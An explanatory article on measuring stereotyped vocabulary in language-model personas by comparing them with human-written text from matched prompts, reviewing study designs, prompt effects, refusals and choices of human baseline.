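# Measuring stereotyped word use in model-written text against human text from the same prompts

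## What is compared, and why human text is needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use different words when they write about people from different groups. Researchers measure this by sending a model the same prompt many times and changing only the identity label (the words that name a group, such as "Black woman" or "White man"). They count which words appear more often for one group than for another. Some studies also collect text that people wrote from the same prompt, to see how far human word use differs in the same ways.

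In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write first-person descriptions of people of various races and genders. For an Asian woman, GPT-4 wrote, "My petite frame is both elegant and unassuming", and for a White man, "I have pale skin, which sometimes reddens in the sun". Researchers call this kind of short description of an imagined person a persona.

The difference between these two sentences may have explanations other than a stereotype. "Petite" fits an old image of Asian women, but Asian women are also smaller on average than White men, so part of the contrast may be plain description. People given the same instruction might have used the same word. Or GPT-4 may write ornately about everybody, in which case "elegant" is weak evidence about how it portrays Asian women in particular. More model text would help test some of these explanations, but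 only text by people can show what people would have written.

### Stereotype, harm, register, distinctive word

Definitions of *stereotype* differ in what a researcher must know to apply them. The psychologist Gordon Allport, quoted in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026), defined a stereotype as an exaggerated belief about a social category. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) similarly defines it as an overgeneralized belief about someone's personal attributes, based on the group they belong to. To apply either definition strictly, a researcher has to know what the group is really like. Cheng and colleagues avoid this requirement by defining a stereotype as a trait that earlier work has documented as broadly associated with a group, in ways that make existing social hierarchies seem natural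 and fixed. This definition is easier to use when counting words, because a researcher can check whether the literature on images of Asian women documents elegance as a stereotype, but has no data on how elegant Asian women are. However, it excludes any trait that scholars have not yet written about, even if a model repeats it often.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count positive and neutral generalizations as stereotyping, including the "model minority" myth. They describe stereotyping language as presenting members of a group as similar to one another and different from other groups, and treating the trait as a sign of truly belonging. A single persona describes one woman and makes no claim about other women, so the method uses counts to look for this sameness across many texts.

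A *representational harm* arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) adopt this definition from earlier work and distinguish representational harm from allocational harm, such as the unfair distribution of credit or jobs. They read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour, to whom, or why. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does from its effect in the world, and they place the harm in the effect, which is the further strengthening of a harmful social hierarchy. Word counts measure only the behaviour, so showing harm requires a separate argument about which hierarchy the words support.

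The term *register* comes from linguistics. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, use it for a variety of language that goes with a particular situation and has features suited to it. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other. They use *style* for features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. The two are hard to separate in model text, so here register means, more broadly, the vocabulary and grammar typical of a kind of writing or writer, whatever the subject. For example, GPT-4's White man begins his self-portrait in front of a mirror, and so does a Black woman it portrayed for the same study. Two examples are weak evidence, but the mirror looks more like a feature of GPT-4's register than a stereotype about either group.

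A *distinctive word* is one that appears more often in one set of texts than in another, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. A *marked word* is one that is distinctive of the group whose portrayal is being studied (the target group). The usual test takes the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds in the two sets and divides it by its standard error to give a z-score. A z-score above 1.96 conventionally counts as significant. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) applied this test to feedback that models wrote on student essays, and also required a word to occur at least 30 times. A distinctive word is not necessarily a stereotype, since "she" will be distinctive of almost any set of texts about women.

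### The four cells

A full comparison needs four sets of texts, or a four-cell design. A model writes about the target group and a comparison group, often White people or men, and people write about the same two groups to provide a human baseline. Comparing different pairs of cells answers different questions.

| Texts compared | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|
| Model on target group, model on comparison group | Whether the model uses different words for the two groups |
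| People on target group, people on comparison group | Whether people do so too, and with which words |
| Model on target group, people on target group | Whether the model's portrayal of the target group differs from people's, for any reason at all |
| Model on comparison group, people on comparison group | How far the model's wording differs from people's even when the target group is not the subject |
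| The model's gap between groups, people's gap between groups | Whether the model separates the groups more sharply than people do |

Two sets of texts about the target group, one by the model and one by people, are not enough to separate stereotyped word use from the model's general habits. If GPT-4 writes "elegant" more often than people do about everyone, the word will also stand out in its texts about Asian women. Texts about a comparison group make it possible to correct for this. Subtracting the gap between the two groups in human texts from the same gap in the model's texts, a difference of differences, removes habits that affect both groups equally.

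### What model text cannot show by itself

A researcher can use model-written text alone to show that a model writes differently about two groups, and can argue from the literature that the difference follows a known stereotype. These findings are useful, but showing that the model stereotypes more than people do requires measuring the same difference in human text.

Personality ratings show why a human baseline is needed, though they are scores and not words. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had the models fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about that person. They then measured the gap between the ratings of women and men on Emotionality, in standard deviations, and compared it with the gap in people's answers about themselves. In English,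 the gap was 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human gap in the United States is 0.98, so Claude's was larger than the human gap and Gemini's was smaller. In Korean, Gemini's gap shrank to 0.64 but exceeded the human gap in Korea, which is 0.41. Without the human figures, both English results would look like gender stereotyping, and Gemini's Korean result would look like an improvement.

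The two kinds of figure are only loosely comparable because people were describing themselves, while the models were rating a stranger. Choi and colleagues warn that the figures do not measure the same thing, and they compare only their sizes. One reason to use human text written from the model's own prompt is that it reduces this mismatch.

### Why human text is not a zero point

The human baseline is still biased, because people stereotype too. Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) collected the human texts used in *Marked Personas* for *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, which looked for stereotypes in what people write. Groups also differ in fact, so a Black woman describing herself may mention braids because she wears them. A gap between groups in human text therefore reflects both stereotypes and accurate description, and a word count alone does not separate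 them.

The choice of human baseline can even reverse the conclusion. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. When they asked eight models the same question outright, the answers followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. When they asked the models for a script or other piece of media about someone in the same role, the answers moved towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Outside the United States, the shift was much smaller and not significant when the prompt was in English. This male skew departs from what people think, as measured by the survey, but is close to what people make in film and television, where about three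 characters in four are male. There is a case for using either baseline to study model-written stories, but reporting only one partly determines the result.

Official statistics can provide the comparison for some questions. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the race and gender of model-written workers in 41 occupations with US labour figures, so it could separate two effects: a uniform shift towards or away from a group, and an exaggeration of skews that already exist in the workforce. But official statistics don't record how many women are graceful or resilient, so for most of the words that matter in a persona, human writing is about the best comparison available.

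### Reproducing, exaggerating, adding

Calling a model's text stereotyped can mean that the model reproduces a pattern found in human text, exaggerates such a pattern, or adds one that human text lacks. The table gives an example of each. Its numbers are invented and give uses of a word per 10,000 words of text.

| Claim | Word | People: target / comparison | Model: target / comparison | People's ratio | Model's ratio |
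|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces | graceful | 4 / 2 | 20 / 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Exaggerates | graceful | 4 / 2 | 20 / 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Adds | resilient | 3 / 3 | 12 / 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the "reproduces" row, the model uses "graceful" five times as often as people do when writing about either group. Anyone who looked only at texts about the target group would report a fivefold excess and might well call it bias. But the ratio between the groups is the same as in human text, so the excess comes from the model's general style. The pattern is still not harmless, because the model repeats the stereotype found in human text and its readers will meet the word more often.

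The claim that a model adds a pattern is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that the pattern is absent from human text. A word can be missing from a few hundred short human texts just because the sample is small. A model can also match the human total while differing on its parts. Choi and colleagues, who call this reorganization, found that Syn-Pro, a model for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese human gap on Emotionality as a whole (0.54 against 0.47), but its gap was too large on sentimentality and too small on fearfulness and anxiety. In word counts, the equivalent would be a model that uses as many stereotyped words as people do, but different ones. Models can also fall below the human gap. DeepSeek in Chinese reached 0.11, against 0.65 for people in Hong Kong, the nearest available baseline.

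Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish exaggeration from addition. They showed abstract art and Rorschach inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. People and models either gave their own associations, with the models playing a member of a group, or predicted those of a group such as women or Republicans. People's own associations hardly differed by group. A classifier that guessed the group from the words was right 46 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. For people's predictions about groups, it was right 57 to 79 percent of the time, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as moderate exaggeration of slight real tendencies. The models' predictions were easier to classify, with accuracy reaching 99.9 percent for introverts against extroverts, though the gap between models and people was smaller for gender.

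High accuracy alone would be equally consistent with strong exaggeration. The argument for addition is that the content of the models' predictions matched neither their own earlier associations nor the actual differences between groups of people. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". Both models are small and date from 2024, so the experiment is better evidence that researchers can test the distinction than of how current models behave.

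### The design of *Marked Personas*

The study by Cheng and colleagues established this kind of comparison. Its name comes from markedness, the idea in linguistics that people label departures from a default but not the default itself. In US texts, writers tend to mention a person's race when the person is not White. Cheng and colleagues therefore used White people and men as their comparison groups.

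Cheng and colleagues crossed five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary), which gives 15 groups. They used six prompts, ranging from a short request to describe a member of the group to a long instruction to write a paragraph in the first person. Each model answered each prompt 15 times for each group, producing 90 personas per group and 1,350 per model, or 2,700 for the two models in the main analysis, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 texts date from December 2022 and the GPT-4 texts from May 2023, so they are evidence only about older models.

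Cheng and colleagues searched for marked words without starting from a list of stereotypes. For a group defined only by race, they looked for words that were significantly more frequent in texts about that group than in texts about White people. For a group such as Asian women, a word had to be significantly more frequent in two separate comparisons, one with texts about White people and one with texts about men.

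Later work has examined model text on a much larger scale. *StereoTales* (2026) covers stories from 23 models in 10 languages, and 247 annotators in the United Kingdom rated associations from those stories. These ratings are judgements about model text, so they cannot replace a baseline of human-written text.

*Marked Personas* has human text for fewer groups and prompts than it has model text. Cheng and colleagues took the human texts from Kambhatla and colleagues, whose Black and White crowdworkers had described themselves and had also written from the perspective of another race. These crowdworkers had answered only one of the six prompts given to the models. The study can therefore compare human and model text only for Black and White people, and there Cheng and colleagues counted words from a stereotype lexicon, a fixed list from earlier research. They identified the marked words from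 model text alone. The study has no human text for Asian women, so its method can test whether "petite" distinguishes GPT-4's descriptions of Asian women from its descriptions of White people and of men, but not whether people would have used the word less.

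## Giving people and models the same prompt

A prompt includes the question, the identity label, the grammatical person, the requested length, the intended reader and any system instruction (text that a developer places before the conversation to set how the model behaves). If people and the model get different versions of any of these, their words will differ for that reason alone, and a word count cannot separate this effect from stereotyping.

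### The identity label

In *Marked Personas*, the models' prompts always included a label, but the human texts came from two prompts, only one of which did. When Kambhatla and colleagues' crowdworkers described themselves, they read only "Please describe yourself. Write a full paragraph of 5-6 sentences or more." When they wrote as an imagined person, they read a longer prompt that included a label, such as "Black woman".

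Naming an identity in the model's prompt but not in the person's is the most serious mismatch, because it makes identity the topic only for the model. A woman describing herself can fill a paragraph with her job, her children and her bad knee, and may never mention race. The model is given only the label, so it has little else to write about. Words for skin, hair, ancestry and pride will be more frequent in its text, even if people would use them just as often after reading the same label.

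Subtracting the comparison group does not solve the problem, because a label affects groups differently. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found "heritage" among the most frequent marked words for Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. For White men, the list included "outdoor", "computer" and "beer". The label adds heritage words mainly to one side of the comparison, so they remain in the difference of differences.

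The crowdworkers' imagined texts are a closer match, because their long prompt was one of the six that Cheng and colleagues gave the models. But the crowdworkers were writing about a race other than their own. A new study could instead put the label into the self-description prompt: "You told us that you are a Black woman. Please describe yourself as a Black woman." These texts would be less natural than ordinary self-descriptions, but collecting both versions would also show how much of the gap between people and models comes from the label.

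### Names and interviews instead of labels

Lutz and colleagues measured how much models' writing changes with the way a prompt conveys identity. They reviewed 47 earlier papers and built nine prompt types by combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying the group. A prompt could assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview transcript in which the interviewee has already answered questions about identity. It could convey the group with an ordinary label, a form-like label ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

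Five open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 received these prompts: two Llama models from Meta, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 3. The 15 groups were the same as in *Marked Personas*, except that "Hispanic" replaced "Latine". Each model wrote 100 self-descriptions for every combination of group, prompt type and phrasing (one of two), or 27,000 in all, and the same number of social media bios.

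Lutz and colleagues counted marked words by applying the test from *Marked Personas* to each group within each prompt type. They counted the different words that passed, regardless of how often each occurred. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature of the prompt changed that count across both kinds of text.

| Model | Name instead of ordinary label | Interview instead of direct instruction |
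|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |

All ten reductions are significant at p < 0.001. The regression predicts about 45 marked words when Gemma describes a Hispanic man from a direct instruction with a label, and about 26 when a name replaces the label. For OLMo 2 7B, the same replacement lowers the prediction from about 8 words to 4.

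Many marked words have nothing to do with stereotypes, so Lutz and colleagues also calculated the share of self-descriptions that contained words from four stereotyped themes. The themes were resilience for Black personas, heritage and culture for all non-White personas, religion for Middle Eastern personas, and gender identity for nonbinary personas. Names and interviews each lowered the share for every theme in all five models, again at p < 0.001. The paper presents these shares in charts, so the word counts show the size of the effect more exactly.

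It is less clear that the portrayals became fairer. A surname is a weaker cue than a label, and models sometimes associate it with a different group. One of the surnames meant to signal a Black American produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". If "resilience" is missing because the model was not describing a Black American, the text does not show how the model portrays Black Americans. Names carry a similar risk for gender, which is why Lutz and colleagues used the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. instead of the first names Wang and colleagues had used.

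The interview format has a different weakness, because it led models to speak as an AI assistant more often. Lutz and colleagues removed those answers before counting. For some combinations of prompt and group, Gemma did this in every answer. With fewer texts, fewer words reach significance, so part of Gemma's drop of 15.3 may come from lost data. That can't be the whole explanation, because counts also fell for Llama 3.3 70B and both OLMo models, which broke role in at most 2.4 percent of answers.

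The strength of the cue matters in other tasks as well. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models about the user's identity and then asked for advice, judgements or help with writing. They tested 24 pairings of a task with age, gender or race. An explicit statement of identity in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them, while a name in the system instruction did so in only one. They measured answers rather than word use, but their advice to test several cues before claiming bias applies equally to personas.

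### Wording, grammatical person, reader and system instruction

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. When Lutz and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person living in the United States, using the ordinary label, 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions were in a language other than English. The figure was 2.3 percent with the form-like label and zero with a surname. The Spanish words "que" and "la" appear among the marked words for Hispanic men. Answering an English prompt in Spanish may well be a stereotype, as Lutz and colleagues argue, but a study should count it once, as a change of language, rather than again for every Spanish word.

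Prompt wording also changes tone. When Cheng and colleagues added "that you like" or "that you dislike" to a prompt, the most distinctive words changed. But different words don't necessarily mean a different portrayal. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (2025) compared models writing as a persona with the same models writing as a plain assistant, and found surface differences in wording, but the texts stayed generic and stereotyped.

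If people write "I" and the model writes "she", the difference in grammatical person will make "she" and "her" distinctive of the model. The effect on other words may be small. In the experiment by Lutz and colleagues, the third-person format added about 1.5 marked words for Llama 3.1 8B, removed one for OLMo 2 7B, and made no significant difference for the other three models. Researchers should check the texts as well as the prompt, because models do not always write in the person the prompt calls for. The appendix of *Marked Personas* shows GPT-3.5 answering in the first person when the prompt asked for a description of "him" or "her".

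The intended reader affects which details a writer selects. The long prompt given to both people and models includes the words "Others will read what you wrote; your goal is to convince them", and it forbids naming the group outright. A writer who has to convince strangers without using the label will use clues they recognize, such as hair, skin, food or music. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably encourages stereotypes. The crowdworkers' self-description prompt mentioned no reader, so their two sets of texts differ in the reader as well as the label.

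Studies disagree about whether a group label has more effect in the system instruction or in the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) had six commercial models describe demographic groups to different audiences, and found that negative sentiment varied more between audiences when the system instruction named the audience than when the user's message did. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects from the user's message. The two studies used different tasks, so both results may hold. A word-count comparison therefore has to keep the label in the same place for every group and every model, since moving it could change how many negative words appear.

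People read a recruitment notice and a consent form instead of a system instruction. A notice headed "Study of racial identity" would work much like a label, even if the prompt never mentioned race.

### Length and randomness

Longer texts contain more words that can pass a significance test. Lutz and colleagues found between 4.4 and 16.4 more marked words in self-descriptions than in social media bios, depending on the model. Length explains only part of this difference, because the two are also different kinds of writing. Still, a raw count of marked words clearly favours whoever writes less.

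A maximum length, unlike a requested length, can cut a text off before it is finished. Cheng and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 110 English words, and GPT-3.5 to 256. The crowdworkers had a minimum of five or six sentences and no stated maximum. A cutoff removes whatever comes last, which can differ by group. In one GPT-3.5 example, a White man describes his skin, hair, eyes and height before his dog, guitar and work ethic. In another, from the same prompt, a Black woman mentions "strength, resilience, and grace" in her second sentence. Cutting both texts in half would delete his work ethic but keep her resilience, making the portrayals look more different than they are. These are only two texts, but the risk is easy to avoid by setting the limit well above the requested length.

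The response format should also be the same for people and models. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) examined 83 persona prompts from published research and found that more than half required structured output such as JSON, a data format with named fields. Lutz and colleagues also used JSON, with a field for "a detailed self-description". A person given only an empty text box would not be asked for detail.

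*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of 1, which Cheng and colleagues used, the model draws each word according to its estimated probabilities. At lower settings it chooses the most likely words more often, and its texts become more alike. If 80 of 100 personas open with nearly the same sentence, each word in that sentence is counted 80 times, although the model has in effect made one choice. A hundred people are unlikely to write such similar openings. No temperature makes a model equivalent to a crowd, so the best a researcher can do is use one setting for all groups and check whether the main results hold at another.

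### Refusals are missing data

Cheng and colleagues also tried the version of ChatGPT available in May 2023, which often declined to write a persona. One refusal began "As an AI language model, I cannot describe a White man". They counted the outputs that contained the phrase "language model". The last column of the table shows each prompt's share of the texts that would remain if a researcher started with equal numbers from each prompt and dropped these outputs.

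| Prompt, shortened | Person requested | May the text name the group? | Outputs with "language model" | Share of remaining texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine you are one; convince readers | First | No | 0% | 39% |
| Imagine one; describe without naming the group | Third | No | 0% | 39% |
| Imagine you are one; describe yourself | First | Yes | 77% | 9% |
| Describe one from the first-person perspective | First | Yes | 67% | 13% |
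| Describe one | Third | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Imagine one; describe him or her | Third | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Dropping the refusals removes 57 percent of the texts and raises the first two prompts' share from a third to 78 percent. Cheng and colleagues then analysed only those two prompts for ChatGPT. Both forbid naming the group, and one is the prompt they suspected of encouraging stereotypes and had tried to balance with others. The ChatGPT results therefore describe how the model hints at a group when it may not name it. They are not directly comparable with the GPT-4 results, which use all six prompts. Recalculating the GPT-4 results from the same two prompts would show how much the choice of prompts alone changes them.

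Refusals can even create a false difference between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses "graceful" 20 times per 10,000 words under one prompt and 5 times under another, for both Asian women and White women. If it refuses unevenly, the first prompt might supply 80 percent of the words left after refusals about Asian women but only 50 percent of those about White women. The combined rates would then be 17 for Asian women and 12.5 for White women, making "graceful" look over a third more frequent for Asian women.

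Searching for one phrase misses refusals that are worded differently. Lutz and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, label each answer as written by an AI or by a human character, and its labels matched those of human annotators on all the answers they checked. The human data will have gaps too, because some crowdworkers will abandon the task or write a single line when told to imagine being another race, and these workers may differ from the rest.

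### Removing words repeated from the prompt

A model prompted with "Asian woman" will often repeat "Asian" and "woman", and both words will then score as highly distinctive on the test. The published lists in *Marked Personas* still contain repeated prompt words, including "white" for White personas and "asian" for Asian ones. These words won't mislead a careful reader, but they take up places in a list of top words and inflate any count.

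Lutz and colleagues replaced every label, name and pronoun that a model had repeated from its prompt with the placeholder "[identity]". The counting program then has to skip the placeholder. A made-up string would be safer, because models also overuse the actual word "identity" for nonbinary people. The method also misses words closely related to the label. "Middle" and "east" remain among the top words for Middle Eastern nonbinary personas, and "latina" remains among those for Hispanic women.

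Colour words are harder to delete correctly because they don't always refer to race. *Marked Personas* lists "black" as a marked word for Asian personas, presumably because of their hair. If a researcher deletes "black" only where the prompt contained it, "my black hair" loses the word in texts about Black people but keeps it in texts about Asian people. Deleting only the uses that refer to race avoids this, but requires reading each use in context.

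The same rule has to apply to human text. But if a person who saw no label writes "I'm a Black woman", she chose to mention it rather than echoing a label. Researchers should record how often people do this before deleting the words, because the frequency is a useful result.

### Pooling the prompts or analysing each one

Cheng and colleagues analysed the texts from all six prompts together because they found no statistically significant differences in the distribution of top words across prompts. Pooling gave them 90 texts per group instead of 15, so they had a better chance of detecting less frequent words. It also makes a result less dependent on the wording of a single prompt.

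However, with samples this small, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that "resilient" appears in 3 of 15 texts about Black women under one prompt and in 8 of 15 under another. The share more than doubles, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.13. The check also looked only at top words, many of which are labels and physical features likely to appear under any prompt. The frequency of a less common word could depend heavily on the prompt's phrasing without changing the check's result.

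When Lutz and colleagues rephrased their prompts, for example by replacing "You are" with "Act as", the number of marked words changed significantly in only one of the five models, by about 1.5 words. This is only partly reassuring, because the marked words can change while their number stays the same.

Pooling the prompts also complicates the comparison with people. Five of the six prompts have no human counterpart, so the pooled model texts differ from the human texts in both writer and prompt. Keeping only the shared prompt would leave 30 GPT-4 texts about Black men and women, which is too few to measure most words individually but enough to see whether the overall rate of stereotyped words changes much. A better solution is to collect human text for every prompt, calculate the gap between groups separately for each, and average the gaps with equal weight. Refusals and long answers then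 don't affect how much each prompt counts, and a gap that appears under only one phrasing is easy to see.

### A protocol for a matched collection

1. Write at least three prompts, including one that uses a name or an interview in place of a label. Give each of them word for word to people and to models.
2. State the grammatical person, the reader and the length in words. Keep the system instruction the same throughout, and leave race and gender out of the recruitment notice.
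3. If people describe themselves, collect a second set of self-descriptions with the label in the prompt.
4. Set the models' length limit well above the requested length, and discard any text that reaches it. Record the temperature and repeat a sample at another setting.
5. Count refusals, broken roles, answers in another language and abandoned human answers, separately for each group and prompt.
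6. Remove repeated prompt words from all four sets of texts by one rule, and publish the results with and without this step.
7. Calculate the gap between groups for each prompt before averaging. If some models refuse a prompt, repeat the analysis using only the prompts that every model answered.

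## Choosing the people who write the baseline

Even when people and models get identical prompts, the result depends on which people answer. A Black woman describing herself will choose different words from a White man pretending to be a Black woman, and a novelist inventing a Black woman character may differ from both. Any of the three can serve as the human baseline, but the choice changes what it means to claim that a model stereotypes more than people do.

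### Members, outsiders and existing text

| Human baseline | What "more stereotyped than people" means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | The model uses more stereotyped words for a group than its members use for themselves | Whether human outsiders would do the same |
| Out-group imitations | The model uses more stereotyped words than people do when they pretend to belong to the group | Whether members would recognize themselves in either portrayal |
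| Existing text | The model uses more stereotyped words than published or posted writing about the group | Whose view of the group that writing reflects |

Whether a model appears to exaggerate a difference between groups can depend on whether the baseline comes from people describing themselves or from outsiders imitating them. In an invented example, Black people describing themselves use the word "strong" 6 times per 10,000 words and White people describing themselves use it 4 times, a ratio of 1.5. Outsiders use it 15 times when imitating Black people and 5 times when imitating White people, a ratio of 3. A model with rates of 10 and 5 has a ratio of 2, so it exaggerates the gap found in self-descriptions but understates the gap found in imitations.

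People imitating a persona match the model's task more closely than people describing themselves, because a model has no race or gender and every persona it writes is an imitation. But self-descriptions set a stricter standard and are better for testing whether a model can stand in for members of a group.

Novels, film scripts and web pages are plentiful, but their authors were not answering the researcher's prompt. Stories that people post on Reddit in response to writing prompts are a partial exception. Researchers also usually don't know which groups the authors belong to. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that when online text names a group, the author is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member. A baseline of web text about blind people may therefore consist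 largely of what sighted people write about them.

### Black and White writers portraying each other

Cheng and colleagues reused texts that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had collected from crowdworkers for *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*. The crowdworkers wrote both as themselves and as someone of the other race but the same gender, so a Black woman wrote as herself and as a White woman. They lived across the United States, worked through the online platform Prolific and were 30 years old on average.

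The design produced four sets of texts: Black people's self-descriptions, White people's self-descriptions, White people's portrayals of Black people, and Black people's portrayals of White people. Because each person wrote both a self-description and a portrayal, personal habits such as a fondness for long sentences appear in both kinds of text and largely cancel out. Keeping gender constant prevents words about men and women from being mistaken for words about race.

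Kambhatla and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to distinguish real identities from portrayed ones. A classifier gives more weight to the features that best separate the two sets, so a researcher can see which words mark a text as an imitation. Some of the most predictive features of the imitations were known stereotypes. White participants used generalizations and stereotypes more often than Black participants did. Of the four sets, White people's portrayals of Black people contained the most, according to the summary by Cheng and colleagues.

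A classifier could separate real from portrayed identities partly by the effects of the prompt, because the two prompts differed in label and intended reader. Comparing the two sets of imitations avoids this problem, since writers of each race imitated the other under the same instructions.

The imbalance between White and Black writers has at least two possible explanations. White writers may know less about Black people's lives than Black writers know about White people's. Or Black writers may have generalized nearly as much, but scholars may have documented fewer stereotypes of White people, which would make those generalizations harder to recognize.

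### Testing whether models write like members or outsiders

Wang and colleagues compared model text with both kinds of human text to see which it resembled more. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they belonged to the group. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, along with four combinations such as Black women.

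Four models from 2023 also answered 100 times per identity: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group "in American society today". Others asked for opinions on political issues or set annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues deleted explicit identity words before comparing the answers.

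They measured similarity in six ways. The simplest uses *n-grams*, here single words and pairs of adjacent words, and works as follows.

1. List every word and adjacent pair in each text, ignoring repetitions.
2. For two texts, count the items they share and the items that occur in at least one of them.
3. Divide the first count by the second and subtract the result from 1. This is the *Jaccard distance*, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common.
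4. Average the distances between all model answers and all members' answers, then do the same with the outsiders' answers.
5. Test whether the two averages differ by more than chance would produce.

In an invented example, a model answers "I face daily barriers" and a member answers "I face barriers". The first answer has seven items (four words and three pairs) and the second has five. They share four: "I", "face", "barriers" and "I face". Eight items occur in at least one answer, so the distance is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5.

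Averaging over all pairs of model and human answers puts a varied group at a disadvantage. Suppose a model answer lies at distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.94 from three members' answers, and at 0.7 from each of three outsiders' answers. The average distance is 0.78 for members and 0.7 for outsiders, so the model seems closer to the outsiders, even though a member wrote the most similar answer. The *nearest-neighbour* measure takes the smallest distance from each model answer to each human set, then averages these distances over the model answers for each set. Here the smallest distances are 0.5 for members and 0.7 for outsiders, so the measure puts the model closer to the members.

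Two more measures repeat these calculations with Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The last two compare ratings on a five-point scale, one using the whole distribution and the other using the averages. For the first question, the ratings showed how challenging an answer made life sound.

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question, so the two political questions have 48. The table shows the number of comparisons in which model text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

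| Identity | What life is like (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, model text also tended towards the imitations for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). The result for White people depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom remark on their own race, so much of the text that mentions whiteness comes from others. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, they instead point to how often outsiders discuss these groups. In one answer about immigration, a model writing as a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

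The 24 comparisons apply six calculations to the same human texts and to the output of four models, so they are not 24 separate experiments. The result of 23 out of 24 mainly shows that the finding does not depend on one way of measuring similarity. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because in many cases members and outsiders did not differ significantly, and being closer to one of two nearly identical sets of human texts means little.

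Members and outsiders differed more clearly for Black people and Black women. But neither is among the three identities for which all four models were closer to outsiders by most measures on the first question. White people's imitations of Black people may be full of stereotypes, as Kambhatla and colleagues found, but that does not establish that a model's Black personas resemble those imitations.

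Model text can also resemble outsiders' writing for reasons other than stereotyping. A model, like a person who has never been non-binary, has no anecdotes about being non-binary and must write in generalities. The models often mentioned people ignoring a non-binary person's pronouns, while one non-binary writer explained using "both he/him and they/them pronouns". The distance between whole texts does not distinguish missing detail from a stereotype, so a researcher has to look at the words themselves.

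For the racial identities and the combinations of race and gender, outsiders made life sound harder than members did, and the ratings suggest that the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 overstated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women. But people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so some of the excess could come from the change of rater.

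### Annotation, names and newer models

On the annotation tasks, Wang and colleagues found no tendency for models to answer like outsiders. People of different races explained whether messages were offensive, and people of different genders rewrote complaints in a positive light. Identity made little difference to human or model answers, so there was little for a model to get wrong. A null result on such a task therefore does not show how the same model would write a self-description.

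Replacing the identity label with a name often moved the models' answers towards those of group members, at least for Black men and women. Wang and colleagues used names such as Darnell Pierre and Ebony Washington, reasoning that online text includes its author's name more often than their race. The shift was incomplete, and there were exceptions, including Black men in Llama 2. It was also less consistent with White names. They also changed the instruction from "Speak from the perspective of" to "Speak exactly like you are", so the name may not account for all of the shift.

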